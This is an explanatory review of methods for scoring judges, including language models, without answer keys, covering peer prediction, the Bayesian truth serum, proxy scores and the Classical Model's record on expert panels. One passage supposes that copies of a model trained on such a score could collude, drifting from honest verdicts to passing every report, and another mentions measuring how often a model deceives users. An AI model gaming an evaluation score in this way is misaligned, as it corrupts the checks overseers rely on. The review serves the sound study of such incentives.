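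The measure works only if judges can contradict themselves. The Good Judgment Project's website forced each forecaster's probabilities to add up to 100%, which removed this kind of evidence. Assessors can instead ask related questions separately. For example, the chance of a major AI accident by 2035 cannot be lower than the chance of one by 2030. Researchers now run consistency checks on language models' long-range forecasts, whose outcomes may not be known for years. In one case, reinforcement learning on forecasting questions made an eight-billion-parameter model's long-term predictions much more consistent. It also made the model competitive with much larger ones at predicting events from May to August 2025.

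### Decision similarity

In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) score each judge by average percentage agreement with the rest of the panel. This is simpler than a latent-variable model because it ranks the judges without estimating their accuracies.

In the earlier example of three independent judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the pairs agreed on 74%, 66% and 62% of reports. The most accurate judge's similarity score is the average of 74% and 66%, or 70%. The other two score 68% and 64%, so the similarity scores rank the three judges correctly.

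To see when this works, consider two judges, i and j, on a panel of N. Their agreement with each other counts equally towards both scores, so only their agreement with the remaining judges can separate them. If the remaining judges have an average accuracy of p̄, the expected difference is

Sⱼ − Sᵢ = (pⱼ − pᵢ) × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × (2p̄ − 1)

The last factor is positive only if p̄ is above one half. If p̄ is below one half, the ranking reverses, as it would for a panel with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

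The formula assumes that judges' errors are independent. In simulations, Kurvers and colleagues found that the ranking was usually still right when errors were correlated, but they warn that it can fail when some subgroups are more closely correlated than others. The two copies of a language model from the previous section are such a subgroup. Each copy has a similarity score of 83%, so both rank above the human expert, who is more accurate but scores 66%.

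Similarity can also favour an undiscriminating judge. Suppose 90% of reports are sound, and a panel has four careful judges, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and a fifth who passes every report and so never catches a flawed one. Two careful judges agree on 68% of reports, but each agrees with the fifth judge on 74%. The fifth judge therefore has the highest similarity score, as well as the highest accuracy.

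### Proxy scores

When judges give probabilities, an assessor can score them against the panel's combined forecast in place of the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, adapt the Brier score in this way:

score = 1 − (judge's probability − proxy)²

If a judge gives a report a 70% chance of being sound and the proxy is 80%, the score is 0.99. The assessor can calculate this score immediately, even for a forecast about 2050.

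The proxy varies by chance, depending on who is on the panel and what they happen to notice. If its average value is m, a judge who states y has an expected penalty of

(y − m)² + variance of the proxy

The judge controls only the first term and does best by stating m. The rule therefore rewards stating the true probability if the proxy is unbiased, meaning m equals that probability. The proxy can be wrong on every question as long as its errors average to zero.

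If the proxy's errors don't average out, the score penalises judges who are right. Suppose the true probability is 60% but the panel's shared bias gives the proxy an average of 75%. A judge who says 60% then loses, on average, 0.0225 points more than a judge who shares the bias and says 75%.

Witkowski and colleagues use a proxy that pushes the panel's mean forecast ȳ away from 50%:

proxy = ȳ² / [ȳ² + (1 − ȳ)²]

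Moving the average forecast further from 50%, for example from 70% to 84%, can help because each forecaster may hold only part of the evidence, which makes the plain average too cautious. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any such proxy will still be slightly biased in practice. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an alternative, surrogate scoring rules, which assume that the consensus is biased and try to model the bias. The assessor then has to estimate how often the consensus is wrong without an answer key.

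### Peer prediction

Paying judges for agreement tempts them to hide unusual opinions. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose reputation is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would encourage the buyer to leave a dishonest positive review.

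Their solution, peer prediction, uses each judge's answer to forecast the answer of another judge, called the reference judge, and then scores that forecast. In their numerical example, applied to the institute, half of all reports are sound. Each judge is convinced by 85% of the sound reports and 45% of the flawed ones, independently of other judges. By Bayes' theorem, a convinced judge should expect a 71% chance that the reference judge is also convinced, and a doubtful judge should expect a 54% chance.

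If judges were paid simply for agreeing, even the doubtful judge would pass the report, since the reference judge has a 54% chance of passing it. Miller and colleagues instead treat each verdict as a forecast. A pass counts as forecasting a 71% chance that the reference judge passes the report, and a fail as forecasting a 54% chance. They then pay the judge the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the reference judge's actual verdict.

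| | Reference judge passes | Reference judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Judge fails | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If the reference judge is honest, a doubtful judge expects a score of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78), or −0.69, for failing the report and −0.75 for passing it. A convinced judge expects −0.60 for passing and −0.67 for failing. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning no judge can gain by changing strategy while the others stay honest. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so a judge's expected score is highest when the assessor's forecast matches the judge's real beliefs, and an honest verdict produces that forecast.

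The scores are all negative, but adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the incentives. Multiplying the scores can also make reading the report worthwhile. In this example, reading and answering honestly earns only about 0.024 points more than passing the report unread. If a judge values the effort of reading at $20, each point must pay more than about $800.

Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but another is for every judge to pass every report. Each judge then scores −0.34 every time, and a judge who switches to failing reports scores −0.62. Honest judges average −0.63, so everyone scores higher in the uninformative equilibrium. The method also requires the assessor to know the 85% and 45% figures, which are hard to establish without an answer key.

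### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, introduced in 2004, removes the need to know these figures by asking each judge two questions. What is your verdict, and what share of the panel will give each verdict? The score for answer k is

ln(actual share giving answer k / predicted share giving answer k)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the panel's predictions. Judges also receive a second score for the accuracy of their own predictions. An answer thus earns points for being more common than the panel predicted.

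Suppose a large panel of the same judges answers honestly. They fail a flawed report 55% of the time, against a predicted 37.5%, so a fail scores ln(0.55/0.375), or 0.38. They fail a sound report 15% of the time, against a predicted 31%, so a fail scores −0.73. A doubtful judge thinks the report has a 79% chance of being flawed, and so expects to score 0.79 × 0.38 − 0.21 × 0.73, or about 0.15, for failing it and −0.19 for passing it.

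Judges can expect to score higher by answering honestly because their own impressions are evidence of what others will think. Doubtful judges expect more doubt in the panel than convinced judges do, so they expect "fail" verdicts to be more common than the panel predicts on average. This argument requires judges to share the same prior beliefs and update them correctly. The original version also needs a large panel, though Atanasov and Himmelstein note that Witkowski and Parkes developed one for small groups in 2012.

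*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. These items work as seed questions about honesty, because the researchers know that nobody can truthfully recognise them.

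### What later mechanisms do about uninformative equilibria

Under the truth serum, a panel scores zero if its members all pass every report and predict that everyone will do so. Honest judges in the example average about 0.08 for their verdicts. Imperfect predictions reduce their total score, but it stays above zero if the prediction score has a weight below 1.

Some later mechanisms do something similar without asking for predictions, provided that the judges assess many reports. They score two judges by how often their verdicts on the same report match, minus how often their verdicts on different reports match. Judges who pass every report match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score 0. In the example, honest judges' verdicts match 62.5% of the time on the same report and 54.5% of the time on different reports, so they score 0.08.

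This removes the reward for blanket answers, but not for coordinating on something irrelevant. If half the reports are longer than 50 pages and every judge passes only those, the judges agree on every shared report and match on half of the others. They score 0.50, about six times as much as honest judges. Length is easier to observe than soundness, so judges can agree on it more reliably.

More complicated mechanisms are also harder for participants to understand. Lehmann (2024), reviewing the methods that followed Prelec's, suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

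### Surprisingly popular answers

The same two questions can help find the right answer when most judges are wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted, which made it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

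Prelec and colleagues use a model to show why votes and confidence are not enough. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The figures below describe ideal respondents, not survey results.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters and no voters | 67% and 83% | 67% and 83% |
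| Share of yes votes predicted by yes voters and no voters | 86% and 71% | 50% and 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical in the two cases but the correct answers differ, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions distinguish the two cases, because the share voting yes is below every prediction for Philadelphia and above every prediction for Columbia.

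The rule works on a single question and can select a minority's answer without any record of who is competent. Prelec and colleagues prove that, with enough ideal respondents, it selects the best answer given the evidence they hold, though that answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading. A panel could use the rule to overturn a shared error if some members notice it and realise that most others will miss it, but not if nobody notices it. Prelec and colleagues also show that, in theory, predictions can identify the respondents who put the highest probability on the correct answer, so the method might measure competence as well as combine votes.

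### Reciprocal scoring

For questions that will never resolve, Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two independent groups. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, with a larger prize for a smaller value of

(forecast − other group's median)²

If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to research it too and submit their own best estimate.

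Low-effort equilibria exist here too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers all match. They could all answer zero, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is an equilibrium because no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and expects careful researchers to reach the same figure, only the third equilibrium remains.

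This method also rewards forecasters for ignoring private knowledge, such as an important article in an obscure language that the other group will not have seen. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance would be higher for 50 copies of one language model, which would tend to find and miss the same articles.

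Reciprocal scoring relies on transfer too, because the forecasters' track records come from questions that did resolve.

### Honest judges and competent judges

A scoring method can give judges a good reason to be honest and still measure their competence poorly. Suppose a perfect judge, who passes every sound report and fails every flawed one, joins the panel in the peer prediction example. That judge averages about −0.59, against −0.63 for the ordinary honest judges, who judge about 70% of reports correctly. Because the scores vary so much by chance, the gap would take roughly 400 reports to reach twice its standard error. With an answer key, ten reports would usually be enough to tell a perfect judge from an ordinary one, because an ordinary judge would have a 97% chance of making at least one mistake in ten.

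The two aims also diverge when an honest judge knows something that the others don't. Proxy scores and decision similarity can rank that judge last, and reciprocal scoring gives the judge an incentive to withhold the information. Researchers can test how closely such scores track accuracy in practice by hiding known answers until the judges have been scored.

For language models, the incentives matter only if the score affects training or something else leads the model to pursue a high score. A developer who is only scoring a finished model can ignore equilibria and check whether the score tracks accuracy. Ba and colleagues use their model of individual verdicts this way, to flag doubtful verdicts.

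When honesty is a Nash equilibrium, no judge can raise its score by changing strategy alone. But if the developer trains the judges on the score, copies of one model that share training updates change together. They could move from honest verdicts to passing every report, or every long report, if that earns a higher reward.

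## What the records of expert panels show about seed questions

Assessors have used the Classical Model on real panels since the 1980s, and Cooke and his collaborators have published the results. The records contain specialists' estimates about their own fields, along with the true values for the seed questions. Since 2008, researchers have argued over whether these records show that performance weighting beats equal weighting.

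### The panels and their scores

Cooke and Goossens's *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* describes 45 panels that Delft University of Technology and its collaborators had run by 2006. A client commissioned each one to help with a practical problem, such as the spread of radiation after a nuclear accident, the safety of dams or the risks of option trading. Each panel had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions.

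Later panels were more uniform. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. They left out two large programmes, on a volcano in Montserrat and on food-borne disease, because the same experts sat on several of the panels. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, analysed the newer collection, which had by then grown to 49 studies with 516 experts.

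Only 133 of these 516 experts (26%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, a level that about 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would reach. But most panels had at least one expert above that level. In the 33 studies up to 2015, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

Luck can explain part of such a gap. Suppose ten experts are equally overconfident, and their 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time. On ten seed questions, one expert might miss three true values and score about 0.3, while another misses seven and scores about 0.0001. In most such panels, the highest and lowest numbers of misses would differ by at least four, even though no expert is better than any other.

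### Scores on the seeds that set the weights

The simplest way to compare the two weighting methods is to score both combined forecasts on the seeds. The developers use a combined score, statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. In 27 of the 45 older panels, the performance-weighted forecast beat both the equal-weighted forecast and the best single expert. In another 15, it was identical to the best expert's forecast because that expert received all the weight. Equal weighting came first in one panel and the best expert in two.

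The newer panels gave a similar result. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, and its combined score was typically 3.4 times as high.

This comparison favours performance weighting because the assessor uses the same seeds to set the weights and to score the result. If all the experts on a panel are equally good, one will still score best on these seeds by luck. Performance weighting gives that expert most of the weight, so the combined forecast scores well on these seeds but has no advantage on new ones.

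### Leaving out one seed at a time

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised.

Clemen removed one seed question, recalculated the weights from the others, used them to forecast the missing answer, and repeated this for every seed question. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weighting would happen about 21% of the time.

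Lin and Cheng applied the same technique to more of the older panels. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) extended the analysis to 40 studies, and the difference was no longer significant.

Cooke disputed both Lin and Cheng's figures and their technique. Their 2008 scores often differ from the Delft records even before they leave out any seed questions. They give performance weighting a combined score of 2.53 for a panel on sulphur trioxide, where the records give 0.55, and 0.09 for a panel on atmospheric dispersion, where the records give 0.60. Cooke could not match six of their 28 studies to any panel in the database. Old software and dropped questions might account for some of the differences, but Cooke found no explanation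 for most of them.

Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, uses a coin example to argue that leaving out one seed is biased against performance weighting. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. The coin then lands heads in five of ten tosses. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to these results, the two weights are equal and the combined forecast is 50%.

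Now the assessor leaves out one of the tails. The other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast for heads becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The missing toss was a tail, and this forecast gives tails a probability of 32%. Leaving out a head shifts the weights the other way, so the forecast again gives the actual result a probability of 32%. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood under performance weighting is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of the likelihood under equal weighting.

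This example relies on an exact tie, which happens in only about a quarter of sets of ten fair tosses. If the coin lands heads seven times and the assessor leaves out one head, six heads and three tails remain, so the forecast correctly leans towards heads. Suppose the assessor scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the missing toss. Leaving one out gives an unbiased estimate of how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth, when averaged over all possible sets of ten tosses.

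Cooke's objection is stronger when applied to the Classical Model itself. Clemen pooled forecasts that came from different sets of weights, but statistical accuracy depends on the whole pool, not on each forecast separately. The weights can also change a lot when one seed is removed. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with 23 seeds, one expert's weight was 77% with all the seeds, but ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which seed was left out. Cooke uses this as an argument against Clemen's technique, but it is also a reason to doubt such weights.

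Clemen's 14 studies were also too few to settle the question. Cooke simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster and a mildly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 90 studies with ten seed questions each. According to Cooke, performance weighting and equal weighting usually differ in calibration by no more than these two forecasters do.

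### Training seeds and test seeds

An assessor can instead set aside several seeds at once, calculating the weights from the training seeds and scoring the combined forecasts on the test seeds. In 2008 Cooke did this with 13 panels that each had at least 16 seeds. He split each panel's seeds in half and used each half once for training and once for testing, which gave 26 comparisons.

In 2014 Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible division of each study's seeds into two groups. Ten seeds can be divided in 1,022 ways, and 17 seeds in 131,070. Some of their 62 studies were pieces of larger ones, which they had split to save computing time. Performance weighting did better in 31 of the 40 studies that remain after removing these pieces and any studies that also appear in the newer collection.

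Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of the same code to the 33 newer studies, but based their main result on divisions that used about 80% of the seeds for training. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training. For each choice, the assessor calculates the performance weights from those eight seeds, then scores the performance-weighted and equally weighted forecasts on the other two. The assessor averages each method's combined score over all 45 choices and divides the average for performance weighting by the average for equal weighting. A ratio above 1 counts as a win for performance weighting.

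| Analysis | Seeds used for testing | Wins for performance weighting | Chance of at least as many wins if the methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | 9 of 14 | 21% |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 | 0.5% |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014 | Every possible share | 45 of 62 | 0.02% |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | About 20% | 26 of 33 | 0.07% |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2019 | About 20% | 42 of 49 | 0.00002% |

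The probabilities in the last column assume that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful for the 26 from 2008 because each panel supplied two. Cooke gives 0.12% for these 26, but that is the chance of 21 or more wins. The last two rows also overlap, because the 49 studies include the earlier 33. If the results for those 33 did not change, performance weighting won in all 16 studies added since.

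The results also depend on the share of seeds used for training. In 2013 Cooke recommended training on fewer than half of the seeds and keeping at least eight for testing. When Colson and Cooke trained on 10% to 40% of the seeds, performance weighting won in only 19 to 22 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, 19 or more wins would happen 24% of the time. Training on 80% gave 26 wins, which tied for the highest count of any share they tried. Averaging over all the shares gave 23 wins, and equally good methods would produce 23 or more only 1.8% of the time.

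Colson and Cooke had good reasons to choose 80%. Weights based on one or two seeds are mostly noise, and no assessor would use them in a real study, whereas weights based on eight seeds are closer to those a ten-seed study would use. But two test seeds give a very coarse score, because statistical accuracy can then take only five values. These run from 0.007, when both true values fall below (or both above) the expert's 90% ranges, to 0.94, when both fall inside the ranges but on opposite sides of the medians.

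Even when each training set contains 80% of the seeds, the weights can change completely from one set to another. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one of the 560 training sets, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the particular weights a study uses.

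### Narrower ranges and lower accuracy

Performance weighting's advantage shrinks on new seed questions. For the 33 studies, its combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting on the seeds used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the test seeds. Across all 49 studies, the typical ratio on test seeds was 1.6.

Equal weighting did better on statistical accuracy alone, averaging 0.54 on the test seeds against 0.43 for performance weighting. Colson and Cooke consider differences of this size small compared with the gaps between experts on the same panel.

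The difference is easier to judge as how often the 90% ranges contain the true value. With two test seeds, a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an average statistical accuracy of 0.56. If true values fall above and below the ranges equally often, an average of 0.54 means the ranges contain the true value about 88% of the time, and an average of 0.43 means they contain it about 74% of the time. These figures are rough because some studies had more than two test seeds and calibration varied between studies.

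In return, performance weighting gave about twice the informativeness, with ranges roughly half as wide. Multiplying the calibration ratio, 0.43/0.54, by 2 gives 1.6, which is close to the typical ratio for the combined score. The wins in the table therefore come from narrower ranges, not from better calibration.

The better method depends on the decision. If an institute needs a best guess of how often a model deceives its users, with a reasonably narrow range, performance weighting is better. If the institute will release the model only when the top of the range is below a safety limit, a range that misses the true rate a quarter of the time could be much worse than a wide one. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weighting when its calibration is acceptable.

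The quality of the best expert affects the result more than the size of the panel or the number of seeds. Across the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it was lower. In a study of surgical procedures, the best expert's statistical accuracy was only 0.03. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting on the seeds that set the weights, 0.61 against 0.36, but less than half the score of equal weighting on the test seeds. Colson and Cooke suggest that the assessor might prefer equal weights for a study in which performance weighting scores higher only on the seeds that set the weights.

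### Errors in the best estimates

The combined score doesn't measure how close the medians are to the true values, so errors in the medians provide a separate check. In the analysis by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions on test seeds. These predictions all come from repeated divisions of the same 62 studies, so their number adds less certainty than it appears to.

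Cooke and colleagues found that the errors of equal weighting were 1.58 times as large as those of performance weighting, so performance weighting made the errors about 37% smaller. They report this ratio as bringing predictions 58% closer to the truth.

The 58% figure also comes from a comparison with a weak form of equal weighting, which averages the experts' medians. An assessor can do better by averaging the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result, which is how the Classical Model combines forecasts. The errors of performance weighting were only about 18% smaller than the errors of this version. Both comparisons use the same seeds to set the weights and measure the errors, so the advantage on new questions is probably even smaller.

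### Scrambling the experts

Cooke and colleagues also tested the experts without combining their forecasts. Their "Random Expert Hypothesis" is that the experts on a panel are interchangeable and their scores differ because of luck, such as who was tired or distracted that day. If so, it should not matter which expert gave which answer.

Suppose a panel has 15 experts and ten seeds. To create the first scrambled expert, the assessor picks one of the 15 answers to each seed at random. The second scrambled expert gets random picks from the remaining answers, and so on until the last one gets whatever is left. The scrambled panel contains the same answers as the real one, so the equal-weighted forecast is unchanged, but scrambling removes any consistent difference between experts. The assessor repeats this 1,000 times and compares the real panel's scores with those of the scrambled panels.

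The comparison can use a panel's average score, because scrambling changes the average when experts differ. In the earlier example, Expert A missed two of ten true values and had a statistical accuracy of 0.83, while Expert B missed six and scored 0.002, for an average of about 0.42. If scrambling produces two experts who each miss four, with two misses at each end, both score about 0.10. The average falls to about 0.10 because the good answers are now split evenly between the two experts.

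If experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would be above the 95th percentile of its scrambled versions in about 2.45 of the 49 studies. It was above that level in 20, and the chance of this by luck is less than one in a trillion. In 42 studies, the real average was above the median of the scrambled versions. Nane and Cooke later applied the test to the experts' medians, which are their best estimates. The lowest average percentage error of any expert on the panel was below the median of the scrambled versions in 38 of the 49 studies, so experts also differ consistently in the accuracy of their best estimates.

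This is strong evidence that many panels contain consistently better and worse experts, but not that every panel does. In seven of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was no higher than the scrambled median. A panel of interchangeable experts has about an even chance of this result, so roughly 14 of the panels could have been made up of interchangeable experts.

Cooke and colleagues get a lower figure of about 11 by adding up the p-values for the 49 studies, which they mistakenly interpret as the expected number of false rejections. If the experts in all 49 panels were interchangeable, the p-values would average 0.5 and add up to about 24.5, but all 49 rejections would be false.

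An assessor can believe that experts differ and still weight them equally, because a few seeds may not show reliably who is better. Cooke and colleagues argue instead that equal weighting assumes experts are interchangeable, so anyone who rejects that assumption must also reject equal weighting. But in Cooke's simulations with ten seeds, an expert whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 60% of the time had a 14% chance of scoring higher than a perfectly calibrated one. With five seeds, the chance was 24%.

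The test also does not show why some experts do better. They may know more about the subject, or they may habitually give wider ranges. That habit could carry over to the target questions even if their knowledge did not.

### Differences between questions

The scrambling test shows that experts differ, but not how much those differences matter compared with differences between questions. Nane and Cooke compared the two in the 23 studies with at least ten experts and ten seeds. As in the ice-sheet study described earlier, they recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained much more of the variance in these positions than differences between experts did.

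This is consistent with the scrambling test. Scrambled experts answer the same questions as real ones, so a question that surprises everyone affects both panels equally. The variance figures can also fail to reflect differences in overconfidence.

But the finding does limit what weighting can achieve. Giving more weight to the experts who give better answers cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel makes. If the true value is above every expert's median, it is also above the median of the combined forecast, whatever weights the assessor chooses.

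The choice of seed questions can affect a whole panel's scores. If every expert scores poorly, an assessor should check whether a few unusual seeds are responsible before concluding that the experts are incompetent.

### Independence of the evidence

Much of the evidence for performance weighting comes from people who developed or use the method. Cooke co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2024 analyses, and Mazzuchi co-wrote those of 2014 and 2019. Cooke also co-wrote the comparison of five accuracy measures that Rongen, Nane and colleagues published in 2025, which reuses the same 49 studies. Clemen, and Lin and Cheng, who are outside this group, found less favourable results, but they relied on leaving out one seed question at a time.

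Cooke and colleagues complain that sceptics, including Winkler and colleagues in a 2018 working paper, seem to have to do no more than raise doubts. The complaint is partly fair, because the developers of performance weighting have published their data and anyone can reanalyse them. But performance weighting needs seed questions and takes more work than equal weighting, so its supporters have to show that its results justify the extra work.

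Errors in computer code have affected both sides. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani's program contained minor errors that were found after publication, and as of 2017 nobody had recalculated their original results. Flandoli and colleagues wrote their own program and found that performance weighting generally did well. Cooke checked their results for two data sets against those from the corrected Eggstaff program, which gave performance weighting a lower statistical accuracy, 0.15 instead of 0.23 in one and 0.28 instead of 0.45 in the other. In both, this was lower than the statistical accuracy of equal weighting.

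The combined score also favors the Classical Model over methods with other aims, because it measures the two qualities that the model uses to set its weights. The results for medians partly address this concern because they use a different score.

### From seeds to targets

None of these tests shows whether performance carries over from the seeds to the target questions. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that if the differences between experts did not persist beyond the seeds, this would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting. They expect the question to remain open for some time.

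Cooke and Goossens, citing the 1988 paper that introduced the Classical Model, report that experts' performance on almanac questions, which test general knowledge, does not predict their performance on questions from their own field. The method therefore takes its seed questions from the experts' field. In a few studies, researchers later learned the answers to some of the target questions and could check the experts' forecasts directly.

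## Case studies of seed questions in use

The answers to target questions seldom become known, so anyone relying on a panel has to judge whether its performance on the seed questions carries over to the targets. They have to base that judgment mostly on where the seed questions came from and how closely they resemble the targets.

### Criteria for choosing seeds

In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) advise assessors to look for seeds in forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual subgroups of published data. The seeds should also be closely related to the targets, because people in the field will reject the weights if they don't accept the seeds as a fair test.

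Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, add that a seed should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that experts cannot form a judgment. They prefer questions about future events to those about past ones, and recommend that at least two people who know the subject review every seed. They acknowledge that deciding which seeds are relevant is partly subjective, and call for research on how distant seeds can be from the target questions before performance on the seeds stops predicting performance on the targets.

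### The 2018 ice-sheet panel

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked experts how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 under warming of 2 °C and of 5 °C. For each ice sheet, the experts estimated changes in snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea. Thirteen experts met in Washington in January 2018 and nine met near London in February. The analysis included 20 of them, leaving out two who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline figures.

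All 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. The briefing gave an example from an earlier panel, which asked how much mass per square metre Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–2010. Its subject is close to that of the target questions, but its scale and period are not. An expert could know the Icelandic data well and still misjudge whether Antarctic ice cliffs will collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* raises this doubt about sea-level panels in general, because experts are hard to test against known data when nobody has observed the process they are predicting.

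The experts' statistical accuracy ranged from about 0.00000001 to 0.52, and six of the 20 scored above 0.05. Their informativeness on the seeds varied much less, from 0.95 to 2.44. The expert with the highest statistical accuracy was also the least informative.

The experts on the panel often made the same mistakes, so their results varied far more between questions than between experts. Nane and Cooke list the results for every expert and seed. On one seed, the true value was above the medians of all 20 experts and above the 95th percentiles of 15 of them. On another, the true value was below the 5th percentiles of 15 experts.

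The cutoff with the best combined score kept only two experts, and their joint forecast scored no better on the seeds than the best expert alone. Bamber and colleagues instead chose a cutoff of 0.01, which kept eight experts, to represent a wider range of views. This lowered the combined score on the seeds only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48. Equal weighting of all 20 experts scored 0.07.

The table shows the forecasts for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, in centimetres of sea-level rise beyond the trend of 2000–2010.

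| Forecast | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| *Treating the contributions as independent* | | |
| All 20 experts, equal weights | 81 | 177 |
| Two experts, performance weights | 51 | 130 |
| *Using the experts' views on dependence* | | |
| Eight experts, equal weights | 46 | 179 |
| Eight experts, performance weights | 43 | 170 |

Excluding low-scoring experts had a much larger effect than weighting the rest. Using only the best two of the 20 experts lowered the median by more than a third, while weighting the eight by performance lowered it by only 3 cm. A coastal planner who uses the lower figures is therefore relying on 16 questions to justify excluding most of the panel.

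The seeds also did not test how well the experts judged the dependence between the ice sheets' contributions. The experts had to judge this because heavy losses from several ice sheets at once would be especially damaging. Including these judgments raised the 95th percentile for 2300 with 5 °C of warming from 823 to 966 cm. The seeds scored only estimates of single quantities, and skill at those may not carry over to judging dependence.

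Bamber and colleagues removed one seed at a time and called the scores "extremely robust", although the statistical accuracy of the eight-expert forecast ranged from 0.29 to 0.66. Cooke and colleagues held out three seeds at a time in their cross-validation and found that weights swung between 0 and 1, which seems to conflict with that conclusion. The cutoff probably explains most of the difference. An expert can have a weight of 1 only if everyone else is excluded, which often happens with an optimised cutoff but is much less likely with a fixed cutoff of 0.01. Keeping more experts therefore makes a forecast less dependent on the choice of seeds.

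The American and European groups also produced similar forecasts. With optimised weights, their medians for 2100 under 5 °C of warming were 48 and 42 cm. This suggests that the result doesn't depend much on which group an assessor consults, but the groups could share errors.

### Repeated panels on Montserrat

Nobody can check the ice-sheet forecasts for decades, but a panel that meets repeatedly can learn from outcomes much sooner. According to Cooke and colleagues, the Classical Model was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat (1995 to 2018, by their dating). Bamber and colleagues describe 14 years of these assessments, with more than 70 repeat elicitations. The method and the quantities being estimated stayed the same while the volcano's condition changed and some experts were replaced.

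They report that the approach performed consistently, which is evidence of reliability but not of accuracy. Repetition also lets an assessor reuse a question, once its outcome is clear, as a seed for new panel members who don't know the answer. Such a seed matches the next target in subject and format, so the main remaining risk is that the volcano's behaviour changes and performance on the seed doesn't carry over to the target. The research institute could do the same with replications of last year's reports, unless newer AI agents make different kinds of errors.

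### The World Health Organization's study of food-borne disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to know how often people catch diseases such as cholera from food, as opposed to water, soil, animals or other people. Most countries had no suitable data, so in 2013 and 2014 the WHO consulted 72 experts about 19 hazards, such as lead and particular bacteria, in 14 regions. The experts formed 134 panels, many of which shared most of their members.

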